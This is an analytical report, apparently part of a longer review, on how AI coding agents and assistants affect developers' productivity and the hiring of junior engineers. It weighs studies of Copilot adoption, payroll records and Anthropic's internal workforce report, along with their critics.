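The person who saved the most time usually had more than two main agents running at once, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. Developers in METR's first trial did one task at a time, so the trial may have underestimated how much agents can help someone who runs several at once. But the extra tasks that people run in parallel may be less valuable.

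### Who gains most from agents

In the field experiments with completion tools, less experienced developers gained more. Sarkar's records of Cursor use seem to show the opposite pattern for agents. Developers accepted the agent's code 6% more often for every additional 6.6 years of work experience, according to Research-Driven Engineering Leadership. Less experienced people were more likely to accept completion suggestions. The link between experience and accepting the agent's code remained after Sarkar controlled for role, sector and seniority.

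Experienced developers also planned slightly more. The same 6.6 years made them 1.6 percentage points more likely to ask the agent for a plan before it wrote any code. People who planned first accepted more of the results. LeadDev reports that nearly two thirds of first messages to the agent asked it to write code, and that experienced developers asked relatively more often for planning and interpretation.

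The type of tool might explain the reversal. A completion tool supplies the next few lines, which helps most if you don't know them. With an agent, an engineer has to describe the whole task and judge a much larger result. An engineer who knows that the shop's newsletter company never checks the database can say so in the prompt, and will reject a page that doesn't account for it.

Skill in specifying and checking work also appears to matter in Anthropic's data. A model rated each person's expertise at the task by how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Novices' sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. In sessions where something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared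 with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar estimated value, so easier tasks probably don't explain the whole difference. But it used the model to rate both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a user may look less expert when the agent keeps making mistakes.

This kind of expertise is different from seniority. Anthropic notes that a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust is a beginner at Rust. Most of the gain came between the novice and intermediate levels, so a junior engineer who has learned a system reasonably well may get nearly as much from an agent as a senior one. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded only slightly more often than others (34% against 29%).

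Another possibility is that different people adopt the tools, or use them for different tasks. Experienced engineers may be better at picking tasks that an agent will get right, like the "slam dunks" Hashimoto set aside each morning. They would then accept more of its code even if it helped them no more than anyone else on any given task. Accepting more code also isn't a reliable sign of good judgement. Designers using Cursor accepted the agent's code 14% more often than engineers did, perhaps because they noticed fewer of its faults.

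Other records don't show a reversal. Daniotti and colleagues found that newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code and the most experienced developers for 28%, though heavier use needn't mean larger gains. Demirer and colleagues found larger percentage gains among less active developers, with both agents and completion tools. But less active developers aren't necessarily junior, and percentages can mislead when someone starts from a low baseline. Going from 2 commits a week to 5 is a 150% gain, while going from 20 to 35 is only a 75% gain but adds five times as many commits.

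The evidence is therefore fairly good that agents are most useful to people who can specify and check a task. It is weaker that they raise senior engineers' output more than juniors'. A company could test the second claim by randomly assigning juniors and seniors either a completion tool or an agent for the same tasks, then counting how much of their code remains in the codebase several months later.

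## Hiring and payroll data

Economists have studied hiring records, job advertisements and payrolls to find out whether companies would have hired more junior engineers if they hadn't bought coding assistants, which records of code can't show. The main difficulty is that the market for engineers was already shrinking when companies began to buy the tools.

Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 large companies from January 2021 to June 2025. Monthly hiring of technical staff rose from 2.5% to 3.0% of the technical workforce during 2021, then started to fall in March 2022, ten months before GitHub launched the company version of Copilot in January 2023. Between 2022 and 2024, the average company's technical hires fell from 55.3 to 39.2 per quarter. Higher interest rates, excessive hiring during the pandemic and a change in how the US taxed software development may all have contributed, so we can't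 infer much about AI from the fall alone.

### Why companies that bought Copilot are a poor guide

An obvious solution is to compare companies that bought Copilot with companies that didn't, since both faced the same interest rates. Raymond and Dillon tried this in two ways, and each gave contradictory answers:

| Comparison | Technical hiring | Technical headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Companies before and after they adopted Copilot | −5.1% | +1.8% |
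| Eventual adopters against other companies, before and after November 2022 | −10.1% | +6.7% |

Copilot appears to reduce employment when measured by hiring, but to increase it when measured by headcount. Both results probably have more to do with 2021 than with Copilot, because the companies that later bought it were hiring unusually fast that year. That left them with more staff, and their hiring then had further to fall.

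### Contract reviews as a natural experiment

Raymond and Dillon relied on the purchasing calendar, which led some companies to adopt Copilot earlier than others for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans.

All the companies already used GitHub's platform for storing and reviewing code. About once a year, each company's purchasing staff met GitHub's sales staff to review the contract. Engineers in a large company can't install an assistant until lawyers, security staff and purchasing staff approve it. Approval takes less effort when these people are already dealing with the GitHub contract, so a company with a review in early 2023 was likely to get Copilot sooner than a similar company with a review at the end of the year.

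The researchers used the review dates on file in December 2022, the month before the launch, so no company could have picked its date with Copilot in mind. Companies with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of junior staff, but those with early reviews were larger, because GitHub's sales staff had tended to sign the biggest accounts early in the year. Allowing large and small companies to follow different trends hardly changed the results.

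The reviews also visibly increased adoption. In the months before a review, about 4% of the companies still without Copilot bought it each month. That share jumped in the month of the review.

### From 7.6% to 29%

A year after its review, a company was about 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than if it had still been waiting for a review, and its technical hiring was 7.6% lower. The 7.6% is an average over all the companies that reached a review, including those that would have bought Copilot anyway and those that never did.

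To estimate the effect of Copilot itself, Raymond and Dillon divided the change in hiring by the change in adoption, much as Cui and colleagues scaled up their results to allow for developers who declined Copilot. This assumes that a review affects hiring only by persuading some companies to adopt. The calculation uses logarithms, where a change of b means that hiring is multiplied by e^b. In the quarterly data, the review changed log hiring by −0.073 and raised adoption by 0.215, so

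−0.073 / 0.215 = −0.340, and e^−0.340 = 0.71.

Hiring was therefore about 29% lower in companies that adopted because of their review. (Dividing 7.6% by 20% gives 38% instead, partly because the 7.6% comes from the monthly data. Using monthly figures throughout gives −0.079/0.193 = −0.41, a fall of 34%.)

From a base of 55 technical hires a quarter, a 7.6% fall leaves about 51 and a 29% fall leaves about 39. The 29% fall is an estimate of Copilot's effect in certain companies. Its resemblance to the overall decline from 55.3 to 39.2 between 2022 and 2024 is a coincidence, since that decline covers the whole sample and all causes combined.

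Scaling up also makes the 29% much less certain than the 7.6%. The monthly 7.6% is statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the 29% runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%.

Existing staff were largely unaffected. Raymond and Dillon found no significant rise in departures, and could rule out an increase of more than about 12%. Companies advertised about 14% fewer technical jobs, and the advertisements didn't stay up noticeably longer, so the companies seem to have wanted fewer people rather than struggled to find them. Technical headcount fell by only 1.6%, which isn't statistically significant. A small change is expected, because the average company had 823 technical staff and the estimated 7.6% fall in hiring means only about 16 fewer hires in a year.

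### Could the reviews have affected hiring in other ways?

The calculation fails if contract reviews affect hiring for some other reason. For example, a company might review its contracts and set its hiring budget at the same time of year. Raymond and Dillon tested this by pretending that each review had happened a year earlier, before Copilot was on sale to companies. They found no significant effect on hiring.

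This test is weaker than it sounds. It covers only two quarters after the imaginary review, while the real effect emerged mostly in the third and fourth. The estimates after two quarters are also not very different, at −0.033 for the imaginary reviews and −0.050 for the real ones, and neither is significant. The test is more reassuring about junior software engineers, for whom the imaginary reviews had an estimated effect of almost exactly zero.

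A general hiring freeze, or the purchase of AI tools for the whole office, should also have reduced the hiring of accountants, but that hiring didn't fall after the reviews. Copilot was also the only AI product that GitHub's sales staff sold, so the companies weren't buying several AI tools at the same meeting.

### The jobs that companies stopped filling

The fall was steepest for junior software engineers. The table shows the effect of a review on log hiring a year later, and the implied effect of adopting Copilot:

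| Group | Effect of review | Effect of adoption | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical staff | −0.073 | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers | −0.108 | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers | −0.034 | −15% | −56% to +64% |
| Systems and infrastructure engineers | +0.050 | +24% | −22% to +122% |

The intervals for junior and experienced software engineers overlap so much that these two rows alone can't show that Copilot affected them differently. The study's stronger evidence comes from combining all eight technical roles. Four involve a lot of coding: software engineers, application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. The other four, which include cybersecurity and systems engineers, involve less.

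Across all eight roles, junior hiring fell no more than experienced hiring. In the four coding-heavy roles, however, junior hiring fell relative to experienced hiring, and the difference from the other four roles was highly significant. The estimates for junior hiring were negative in every coding-heavy role and positive in every other role. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut the share of junior technical hires who went into coding-heavy roles from 72% to 52%.

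This pattern resembles what experienced engineers describe, and would be hard to explain by a company losing interest in young people or in engineers generally. Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior coding jobs consist largely of separate tasks that a manager can specify, hand over and check easily. Experienced engineers also write code, but their jobs combine it with architecture, knowledge of the business and responsibility across teams.

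They measured how much of people's work was coding, but not how routine the work was. Junior software engineers code somewhat more than experienced ones, but measuring the coding share separately for each level barely changed the result. Something else about junior coding work must matter, plausibly that it is easy to hand over. A senior engineer may now do such work with Copilot instead of passing it on, though hiring records alone can't confirm this.

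### Fewer outside hires at both levels

The number of experienced software engineers hired didn't fall detectably, but their backgrounds changed. Three to four quarters after a review, new experienced hires had finished their first degree 1.3 years earlier on average, and the share with a master's degree or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Junior hires showed no such change. These figures rely on self-reported online profiles, and profiles from 2021 and 2022 often lacked the year of the degree.

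Raymond and Dillon also separated outside recruits from people who had held another position at the same company in the previous year:

| Software engineering positions | Filled from inside | Filled from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Junior | −10% (not significant) | −9% (weakly significant) |
| Experienced | +12% (not significant) | −13% |

These are effects of the review, not of adoption, so they are smaller than the 40% above. They complicate the idea that the tools hurt juniors but not experienced engineers. Openings for experienced engineers applying from outside fell at least as much as openings for juniors. The total held up because companies seem to have filled more of the experienced positions with existing employees, although the estimate of that increase is too imprecise to be sure of.

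This fits the argument that familiarity with a particular system is more secure than general experience. But companies may also prefer people whose work they have seen, and the records can't separate the two reasons.

### How far the Copilot result extends

The study covers tools from January 2023 to mid-2025, when Copilot mainly offered completion and chat, and companies hadn't yet had much time to reorganise around agents. Agents could now replace more of the work junior engineers do, or some of the work done by more senior engineers. But if managers cut junior hiring in 2023 because they expected more from Copilot than it delivered, they may since have reversed those cuts.

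The companies are also unusually large and old, averaging 8,284 employees and 47 years in business. A small software company might respond to cheaper code by building more products and hiring more people. Even among the large companies, the 29% applies only to those that adopted Copilot because of a review. Companies eager enough to buy it without waiting may have reacted differently.

Copilot would explain between 10% and 51% of the overall slump in technical hiring, depending on how broadly the estimate is applied. Quarterly hires fell by 16.1 per company between 2022 and 2024. If Copilot affected only the companies that adopted it because of the reviews, it accounts for 3 of the 16.1, or 19%. If it affected every adopter as strongly, it accounts for 8.1, or 51%. A more cautious calculation, which applies the effect of a review directly to every company, gives 10%.

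Eleanor Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which supplied the adoption records. Lindsey Raymond is at MIT and received a Microsoft fellowship. It isn't obvious which result Microsoft would have preferred, since fewer junior hires are bad publicity but also suggest that the product saves labour. Outside researchers will find it hard to repeat the study without access to the same contracts.

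### Payroll records to June 2026

The best-known evidence on young workers covers a much wider range of jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) summarise their study of records from ADP, which handles payrolls for American employers. Their main sample includes 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026.

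Researchers ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, then divided them into fifths. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three fifths (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). A year earlier the gap was 15%. There was no comparable gap among workers over 25. The gap among younger workers came from fewer hires rather than more departures.

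The 19% covers the whole of the most exposed fifth, which includes customer service representatives, accountants and receptionists as well as programmers, although it is often quoted in discussions of programming. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that early-career employment fell substantially in software development, among other occupations. But when they left out all computer occupations, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths barely changed, so coding assistants alone can't explain it.

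After ChatGPT appeared, basic pay grew somewhat faster for young software developers than for older ones, though the difference had narrowed by mid-2026. Other exposed workers did not show this pattern. If employers had stopped hiring the lowest-paid beginners, young developers' average pay would have risen without anyone getting a raise.

The study also compares occupations by the kind of knowledge they require. It measures codified knowledge mainly by the formal education an occupation needs, and tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training it needs. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that depend on tacit knowledge.

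We would expect this pattern from theory, but the evidence for the codified half is weak. That half is no longer statistically significant after controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation, though the tacit half remains significant. Occupations that require a lot of education also differ from others in many ways unrelated to AI.

A comparison based on how people use Anthropic's Claude gives somewhat better evidence. Employment fell among young workers in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, but not in those where people mostly use it to learn, check or improve their own work. Interest rates wouldn't obviously produce that difference, though the two kinds of occupation may also differ in other ways.

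### How much of the payroll gap survives

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some other respect. The table gives the difference in employment growth between the most and least exposed fifths for workers aged 22 to 25, in companies with records since 2018:

| Allowing for | Difference in growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 points |
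| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of graduates | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points (not significant) |

Allowing for education halves the estimate. The job market may have turned against graduates for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the pandemic's disruption of schools and universities. But if AI replaces what people learn in formal education, it should do the most damage in occupations with many graduates, and allowing for education would remove part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range.

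Another reason for caution is that exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged before ChatGPT. In the first months of the pandemic, exposed jobs gained about 13 percentage points on unexposed jobs, relative to 2018 and 2019, and then lost about 30. The first 13 points or so of that loss only returned exposed jobs to their old relative position, which they had reached by November 2022, but the other 17 points came afterwards.

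The gap is also much larger in the ADP records than in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind by 13.2 points in the ADP sample but by only 2.2 points in the survey, which isn't statistically different from zero. The two sources nearly agree in professional, information and financial services, the group that includes software, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. Most of the disagreement comes from education, health care and public administration.

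The authors call their results descriptive. They add that estimates that remove each company's overall hiring trend still point in the same direction, but have become more sensitive to choices about data processing.

### Interest rates and the arithmetic of ageing

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that interest rates explain the fall in young workers' employment better than AI does. Both are economists at Google, which sells AI tools. They examined 238 million US job advertisements and found that vacancies in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise rates. ChatGPT came out more than six months later. Companies couldn't get a version with security guarantees until August 2023, by which time much of that fall had happened.

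They also point out that employment figures for a narrow age group can mislead. Suppose a profession has 100 people of every age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers neither hire nor dismiss anyone. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and leave the 22-to-25 group, and no new 22-year-olds join it, so the group shrinks from 400 people to 300. Older groups stay the same size because younger people age into them. Employment of the youngest workers has fallen by 25%, although employers treated everyone alike.

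Iscenko and Curto Millet found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell roughly in parallel from spring 2022, and that junior advertisements stabilised sooner. If AI were replacing juniors in particular, junior advertisements should have fallen more than senior ones.

They are surely right about 2022. Raymond and Dillon also date the start of the slump to March 2022, when the chatbot did not yet exist and few companies could have replaced staff with AI. The argument is weaker for later years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. Allowing for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates made almost no difference to their estimate, although they concede that the measure relies on rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries. It may therefore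 miss how higher rates affected software companies.

The ageing argument explains why young workers suffer most in any hiring freeze, but the gap can keep growing only if hiring in exposed jobs stays unusually weak. The argument also doesn't apply to Raymond and Dillon's result, because they counted new hires instead of the number of people in an age group. Interest rates are a poor explanation of their result too, because they compared companies with early and late reviews at the same point in time, when both groups faced the same rates.

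The parallel fall in junior and senior advertisements is harder to dismiss. But Raymond and Dillon also found no difference between junior and experienced hiring when they combined all eight technical roles, and the split appeared only in the coding-heavy ones. The advertisement data cover the most exposed fifth of all occupations, a far broader group in which a shift within software teams could easily go unnoticed. Comparing junior and senior advertisements for programmers alone would be a fairer test.

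### The same pattern after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether anything like this had happened before. They used government records of employment by industry to compare workers aged 22 to 24 with those aged 35 to 44.

Their measure is the gap in employment growth between exposed and other industries for the younger group, minus the same gap for the older group. Between the year to September 2022 and the end of 2025, log employment of the younger group fell by 0.143 in exposed industries and rose by 0.082 in others, a gap of −0.225. The gap for the older group was about −0.047. The difference, −0.178, means that employment of younger workers fell about 16% further behind in exposed industries than that of older workers.

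They then applied the same list of exposed industries to two earlier periods:

| Period | Extra change for young workers in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | −0.168 |
| 2008–09 recession and aftermath | −0.193 |
| 2022 to 2025 | −0.178 |

Generative AI can't have caused the first two. The industries now classed as exposed seem to be ones where young people do badly whenever employers cut back, which seriously weakens the case that the recent gap is a sign of AI.

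After both earlier recessions, employment in exposed industries fell for older workers as well, but in the recent period the estimate for older workers is slightly positive, though it may be zero. The recent gap is also outside the usual range for periods without a downturn. Meng and Chen conclude that they can neither attribute the gap to AI nor rule AI out. They first found a similar result in a second government source, but it almost vanished when they gave every combination of occupation, state and month equal weight.

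Like the payroll study, this study covers AI-exposed work in general, so it bears only indirectly on coding assistants. It shows that a gap between younger and older workers, or between exposed and unexposed jobs, isn't enough evidence by itself. Researchers also need to know which employers used the tools.

### Why studies of firms disagree too

Studies that observe AI adoption have found conflicting results. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) used American résumés and job advertisements and found that junior hiring slowed in companies that adopted generative AI. Baird and colleagues (2026) found that companies that adopted Copilot hired more entry-level software engineers. Both results appear in Meng and Chen's survey of the research. In Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on workers' earnings or hours, and no change in job creation at workplaces that adopted AI. Iscenko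 and Curto Millet report that the Danish study also found a fall in early-career employment, but that AI adoption didn't explain it.

The studies probably disagree partly because companies that adopt AI coding assistants differ from those that don't. Raymond and Dillon found that fast-growing employers were more likely to buy Copilot, and that their later hiring can look good or bad depending on the measure and the starting date. If a study finds more junior hiring at adopters, the reason may be that those companies were already growing. The same doubt applies to Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger's result, even though it agrees with the contract-review study.

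Another reason the two studies differ is that hiring changes much faster than headcount. Raymond and Dillon found a 7.6% fall in hiring but no detectable change in headcount after a year, and no increase in departures. A study of existing workers' hours and earnings could therefore find no effect, as the Danish study did, even while employers were hiring fewer people. This doesn't fully explain the difference, because the Danish study also looked at early-career employment.

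Comparing firms can also answer a different question from comparing occupations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group of companies adopts an assistant and another doesn't, and each group used to hire 100 juniors a year:

| What happens | Adopters hire | Others hire | Adopters compared with others | All junior hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other companies take on some of the juniors | 80 | 110 | −27% | −5% |
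| Every company cuts back equally | 80 | 80 | 0% | −20% |

In the first row, the firm comparison greatly exaggerates the loss to juniors as a group. Raymond and Dillon acknowledge that people turned away by large adopters may have found work at smaller companies or in related roles. In the second row, the firm comparison shows no effect, even though junior hiring has collapsed. A rise in interest rates would produce this result, and so would AI if companies that hadn't yet bought it hired less because they expected to need fewer juniors soon. The Danish findings resemble the second row but can't show which cause is responsible.

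Occupation comparisons capture both kinds of change but can't separate the effects of AI from those of anything else that affected the same occupations. A Brookings review lists over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, tariffs and reliance on immigrant workers as other ways in which exposed jobs differ. It also notes that measures of exposure don't agree. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as the ADP records allowed and found that the link remained, so the findings may depend as much on the data used as on the explanation tested.

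Most occupation studies also assume that a job's exposure to AI stays the same. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) used a language model to assess the tasks in 9.4 million US job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the average advertised job contained less work that AI could speed up. About half of that change came from employers advertising different jobs, and about 40% from new task lists for the same kinds of job. If an employer still hires a "software engineer" but asks for less coding and more contact with customers, a count of software engineers won't show the change.

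Wang and colleagues also found that senior advertisements changed earlier than junior ones, mostly because employers shifted to different senior jobs. That doesn't fit a simple story in which AI removes junior jobs first. But advertisements describe what employers say they want, which may differ from the work people end up doing.

Raymond and Dillon's study is the only one of these that observes adoption and also provides good reason to think the timing of adoption was unrelated to hiring plans. It is therefore the strongest evidence that a coding assistant reduced the demand for junior engineers, although its margins of error are wide. Nobody has yet produced a comparable estimate for agents. The payroll records cover the year to June 2026, when agents spread and the gap for young workers grew from 15% to 19%, but they don't show which employers used agents or what they used them for.

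The same method could fill this gap, since software companies also sell agents and upgrades through scheduled contract reviews. Most professional developers already use agents, so researchers may have to compare companies that got a stronger agent sooner with those that got it later. That would show how hiring responds to better agents, but not how many juniors companies would hire without agents.

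## Employers' accounts of junior hiring and training

Raymond and Dillon's hiring records end in June 2025, when coding agents were only starting to spread. The most detailed evidence on the following year comes from employers' own accounts. Employers can explain why they stopped filling a job, which payroll records don't show, but they also choose what to publish.

### Junior hiring at Anthropic

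Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, published a study of its own workforce on 16 October 2026. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) suggest that the company could be a leading indicator for the whole economy because it has built its way of working around AI. They used employment records, logs of AI use, output figures, staff surveys, Slack messages, calendars, interviewers' scorecards and their own interviews with 17 employees.

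Between early 2025 and mid-2026, juniors fell from 27% to 9% of new technical hires at Anthropic, and from 21% to 14% of all technical staff. ("Junior" here seems to mean a low job grade, not a fixed number of years.) *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the study, adds that junior positions had shrunk to 6% of technical job postings. In non-technical departments, juniors still made up about a quarter of both hires and staff, much as before, so the decline wasn't company-wide.

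In January 2026, managers in the core technical teams began to talk about needing fewer juniors. According to Park, the teams that used Claude most had found they could leave more and more coding and bug-finding to it. By April, engineering and research teams had given less priority to lower-grade positions. In a survey that month, most managers said AI had changed the skills they hired for. Roughly one in three managers of machine-learning teams, and one in five managers of software teams, said AI had led them to hire less.

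The timing fits the accounts of engineers such as Karpathy, who found agents far more useful from December 2025. Junior postings at Anthropic also fell most sharply after that month. The survey is more direct evidence of substitution than hiring records, but four fifths of software managers did not report hiring less, and those who did may not have meant juniors.

One employee said that the gain for performance engineers in particular "basically overnight changed what we were looking for". Performance engineers make software run faster, a difficult, specialised job that beginners are rarely given. The results are also easy to check by timing the software, and agents in *Multi-step SWE* did best at this kind of work. If agents changed hiring here first, how easily work can be checked may matter more than whether juniors used to do it.

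### Shares and numbers

Anthropic may employ as many juniors as before, or more, despite the falling shares, because the company tripled in size in a year. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the study's statement that technical hiring kept growing, though more slowly than hiring in sales, finance and recruiting. Technical staff fell from 61% to 56% of the workforce.

Suppose a company grows from 1,000 to 3,000 people while its shares change in the same way. Its technical staff rise from 610 to 1,680. At 21%, it starts with 128 junior technical staff, and at 14% it ends with 235. The number of juniors nearly doubles while their share falls by a third. (Anthropic's own figures cover slightly different periods, so this is only a rough guide to what happened there.)

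New hires are a better measure of current demand than total staff. Juniors used to make up 27 of every 100 technical hires, and at the new share it would take 300 hires to include that many. Anthropic therefore hired fewer juniors than before unless its technical hiring at least tripled.

Fast growth, rather than AI, might explain part of the change. A company that triples in a year needs people who can start work with little supervision, and a famous one can pick from many experienced applicants. However, the non-technical departments grew even faster and kept their share of juniors.

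### More code, and nobody to read it

Commits per engineer at Anthropic were 5.1 times their December 2025 level. To separate the effect of agents from that of the company's growth, Wilmers and colleagues compared 192 engineers who adopted agents with 74 who hadn't. They counted engineers as adopters from their first month with at least five agent sessions. They compared each engineer's output with their own earlier output, allowing for changes that affected everyone in a given month. Adopters produced much more code after they adopted agents.

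The study warns that adoption isn't random, which is a problem with most records of tool use. The 74 may also be unusual, since one employee described constant pressure at Anthropic to use Claude for everything.

According to the study, "more code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact". It compared agent-written code with code that the same person had written by hand, in the same month and the same part of the codebase. Engineers deleted or reversed the two kinds about equally often, with deletions counted over 90 days. That is some reassurance about ordinary bugs, but the comparison is limited because engineers choose which code to write by hand, a poor design can easily survive for 90 days, and code that nobody looks at tends not to get deleted.

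Reading is now the problem. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, reproduces the study's estimates of how long one person would need to read everything their agents produce in a week, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Reading time per week |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 hours |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 hours |
| Finance and accounting | 43 hours |
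| Engineering and research | 424 hours |

A week has only 168 hours, but engineers don't need to read all 6.4 million words, because much of an agent's output consists of intermediate steps. They do need to know which parts matter, and the agents are little help with that. One engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box as urgently as a bleeding finger.

Agents are therefore often idle. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that, in sessions employees ran themselves, about 80% of the elapsed time was spent waiting for a person. Wilmers and colleagues conclude that human attention is the bottleneck. Hochstein objects that they never discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs little, so the 80% figure alone doesn't show that Anthropic is losing anything valuable.

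The study's most quoted figure, that agents worked six hours for every hour worked by staff in August 2026, has the same weakness, because it measures how much Anthropic runs its agents and not how much useful work they do. It assumes a 40-hour week for each employee and adds up the time of every helper agent, so five helpers running for an hour count as five hours.

Employees now spend more of their effort on what the study calls meta-work, such as writing instructions for agents, having one agent review another, and building screens to monitor them. An automatic classifier labelled 22% of a sample of Claude sessions as meta-work, up from 10%. Some press accounts misreported this as 22% of employees' time. The median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and the rise is 16% for technical staff who don't manage anyone.

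Juniors could supply some of the scarce attention, but as in Garicano's theory, they save a senior's time only if they can settle most doubtful cases alone. Whether it makes sense to hire fewer of them therefore depends largely on how quickly a new graduate learns to judge an agent's work.

### Hiring for judgement

Anthropic's interviewers fill in a scorecard for each candidate, and the researchers used a classifier to count the qualities mentioned in the scorecards of several thousand people hired since 2024. For technical jobs, mentions of autonomy and judgement grew, while domain expertise became less prominent. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, reports that mentions of skill with AI tools rose from about 5% to 15% for these jobs. One hiring manager expected models to remain better in some fields than others, and wanted people who could move between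 fields as the models' strengths changed.

Part of this shift could be a side effect of hiring fewer juniors. Interviewers have more reason to comment on the judgement of someone with fifteen years of experience than on a new graduate's, so the scorecards would probably have changed even if the criteria had stayed the same.

In January, Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who leads the work on Claude Code at Anthropic, was also hiring mostly generalists for his team. Hochstein infers that Anthropic trusts agents with the well-defined tasks that juniors usually get, but not yet with work that needs a senior engineer's judgement or independence. Experienced engineers say something similar about their own use of the tools. However, Anthropic's managers seem to place less value than before on the specialised technical knowledge that many experienced engineers have spent their careers acquiring.

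Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told the magazine Reason that the company now hires more very experienced people because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Experienced researchers used to need large teams to run their experiments, he said, and Claude now does that work. The Decoder's headline for its report on the interview, *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, exaggerates, since one in eleven of Anthropic's technical hires in 2026 was still a junior.

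If experienced people are as valuable as Clark argues, training them should also be more worthwhile. Anthropic can avoid the expense of training because other companies have already trained the people it wants. If every software company did the same, they would all be competing for the same experienced engineers, and nobody would be training more.

### What the critics say

*Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) summarises comments from three outside researchers quoted in the Guardian on 23 October 2026. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, said Anthropic's report reads like the work of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no independent auditor had assessed it. The Guardian had reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as early as November. Anthropic didn't respond to the newspaper's questions.

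Anthropic benefits if other employers believe that Claude can do the work of junior staff. Park notes that the company published only aggregate figures, so nobody outside can repeat the analysis. This matters less for the junior shares, which are simple counts from personnel records, than for the claim that AI caused them to fall. That claim depends heavily on what managers said, and managers at an AI company have an obvious reason to credit AI. However, Anthropic also dwells on agents that spend most of their time waiting, which it would be unlikely to do if it only wanted to promote Claude.

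Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, called it "shortsighted" to hand development work to AI while hiring fewer beginners. Morgan Frank of Case Western Reserve University, discussing the wider job market, finds that conditions in occupations exposed to AI worsened before ChatGPT appeared. He also warned of "AI-washing", in which managers blame AI for layoffs they might have made anyway. Anthropic was growing rather than laying people off, but a manager who already preferred experienced applicants could similarly blame AI for hiring fewer beginners.

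The findings may apply less well to other companies. In an earlier study, done when Claude Opus 4 was its most capable model, Anthropic acknowledged that its engineers were in a "privileged position", with early access to the newest tools. Most companies also have old systems, slower growth and less choice of applicants. Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a software company can grow very quickly while hiring proportionally few juniors, but much weaker evidence that a bank's software department will do the same.

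### Employers that kept hiring

Figures from other employers seem to show the opposite. OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) reports a study by the finance company Ramp and Revelio Labs of AI spending and staff numbers at more than 21,000 US firms from early 2021 to early 2026. At the companies that invested most in AI, entry-level staff grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. Anders Humlum, one of the economists behind the Danish study, cites this as evidence against the idea that AI is replacing entry-level workers.

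The two results are compatible. Anthropic would probably score well on Ramp and Revelio's measure, because its junior technical staff seem to have grown in number even as their share fell. Companies that spend heavily on AI are often growing, as Raymond and Dillon found with Copilot, and a growing company can add juniors while adding experienced people much faster. The 12% figure also covers every kind of entry-level job. Researchers would have to compare junior and experienced hiring for the same technical roles to learn whether AI changed the balance.

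*Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (Yu and Moon, 2026) is based on interviews with engineers and students. Two of the engineers, both at South Korean companies, gave some detail on why a company might keep giving work to juniors. One, at a large electronics company, said that he could now do most of what juniors used to do for him, but that the juniors' own work and what they learned from it had hardly changed, except that they now had AI too. The other, at a mid-sized company that trades in used goods, described a series of deliberately small tasks that her team sets for newcomers.

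Yu and Moon suggest that formal training programmes protect junior work at large companies, because managers there don't always assign a task to whoever could finish it most cheaply. They present this as a tentative hypothesis, since it comes from comparing a few individuals.

A startup founder in the same study, by contrast, had dismissed many of his junior engineers in the second half of 2025 and said there had been "no impact whatsoever". When the researchers asked what a junior could do better than a Claude subscription costing 100,000 won (about $70), he couldn't think of anything.

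### "Who will become the next senior?"

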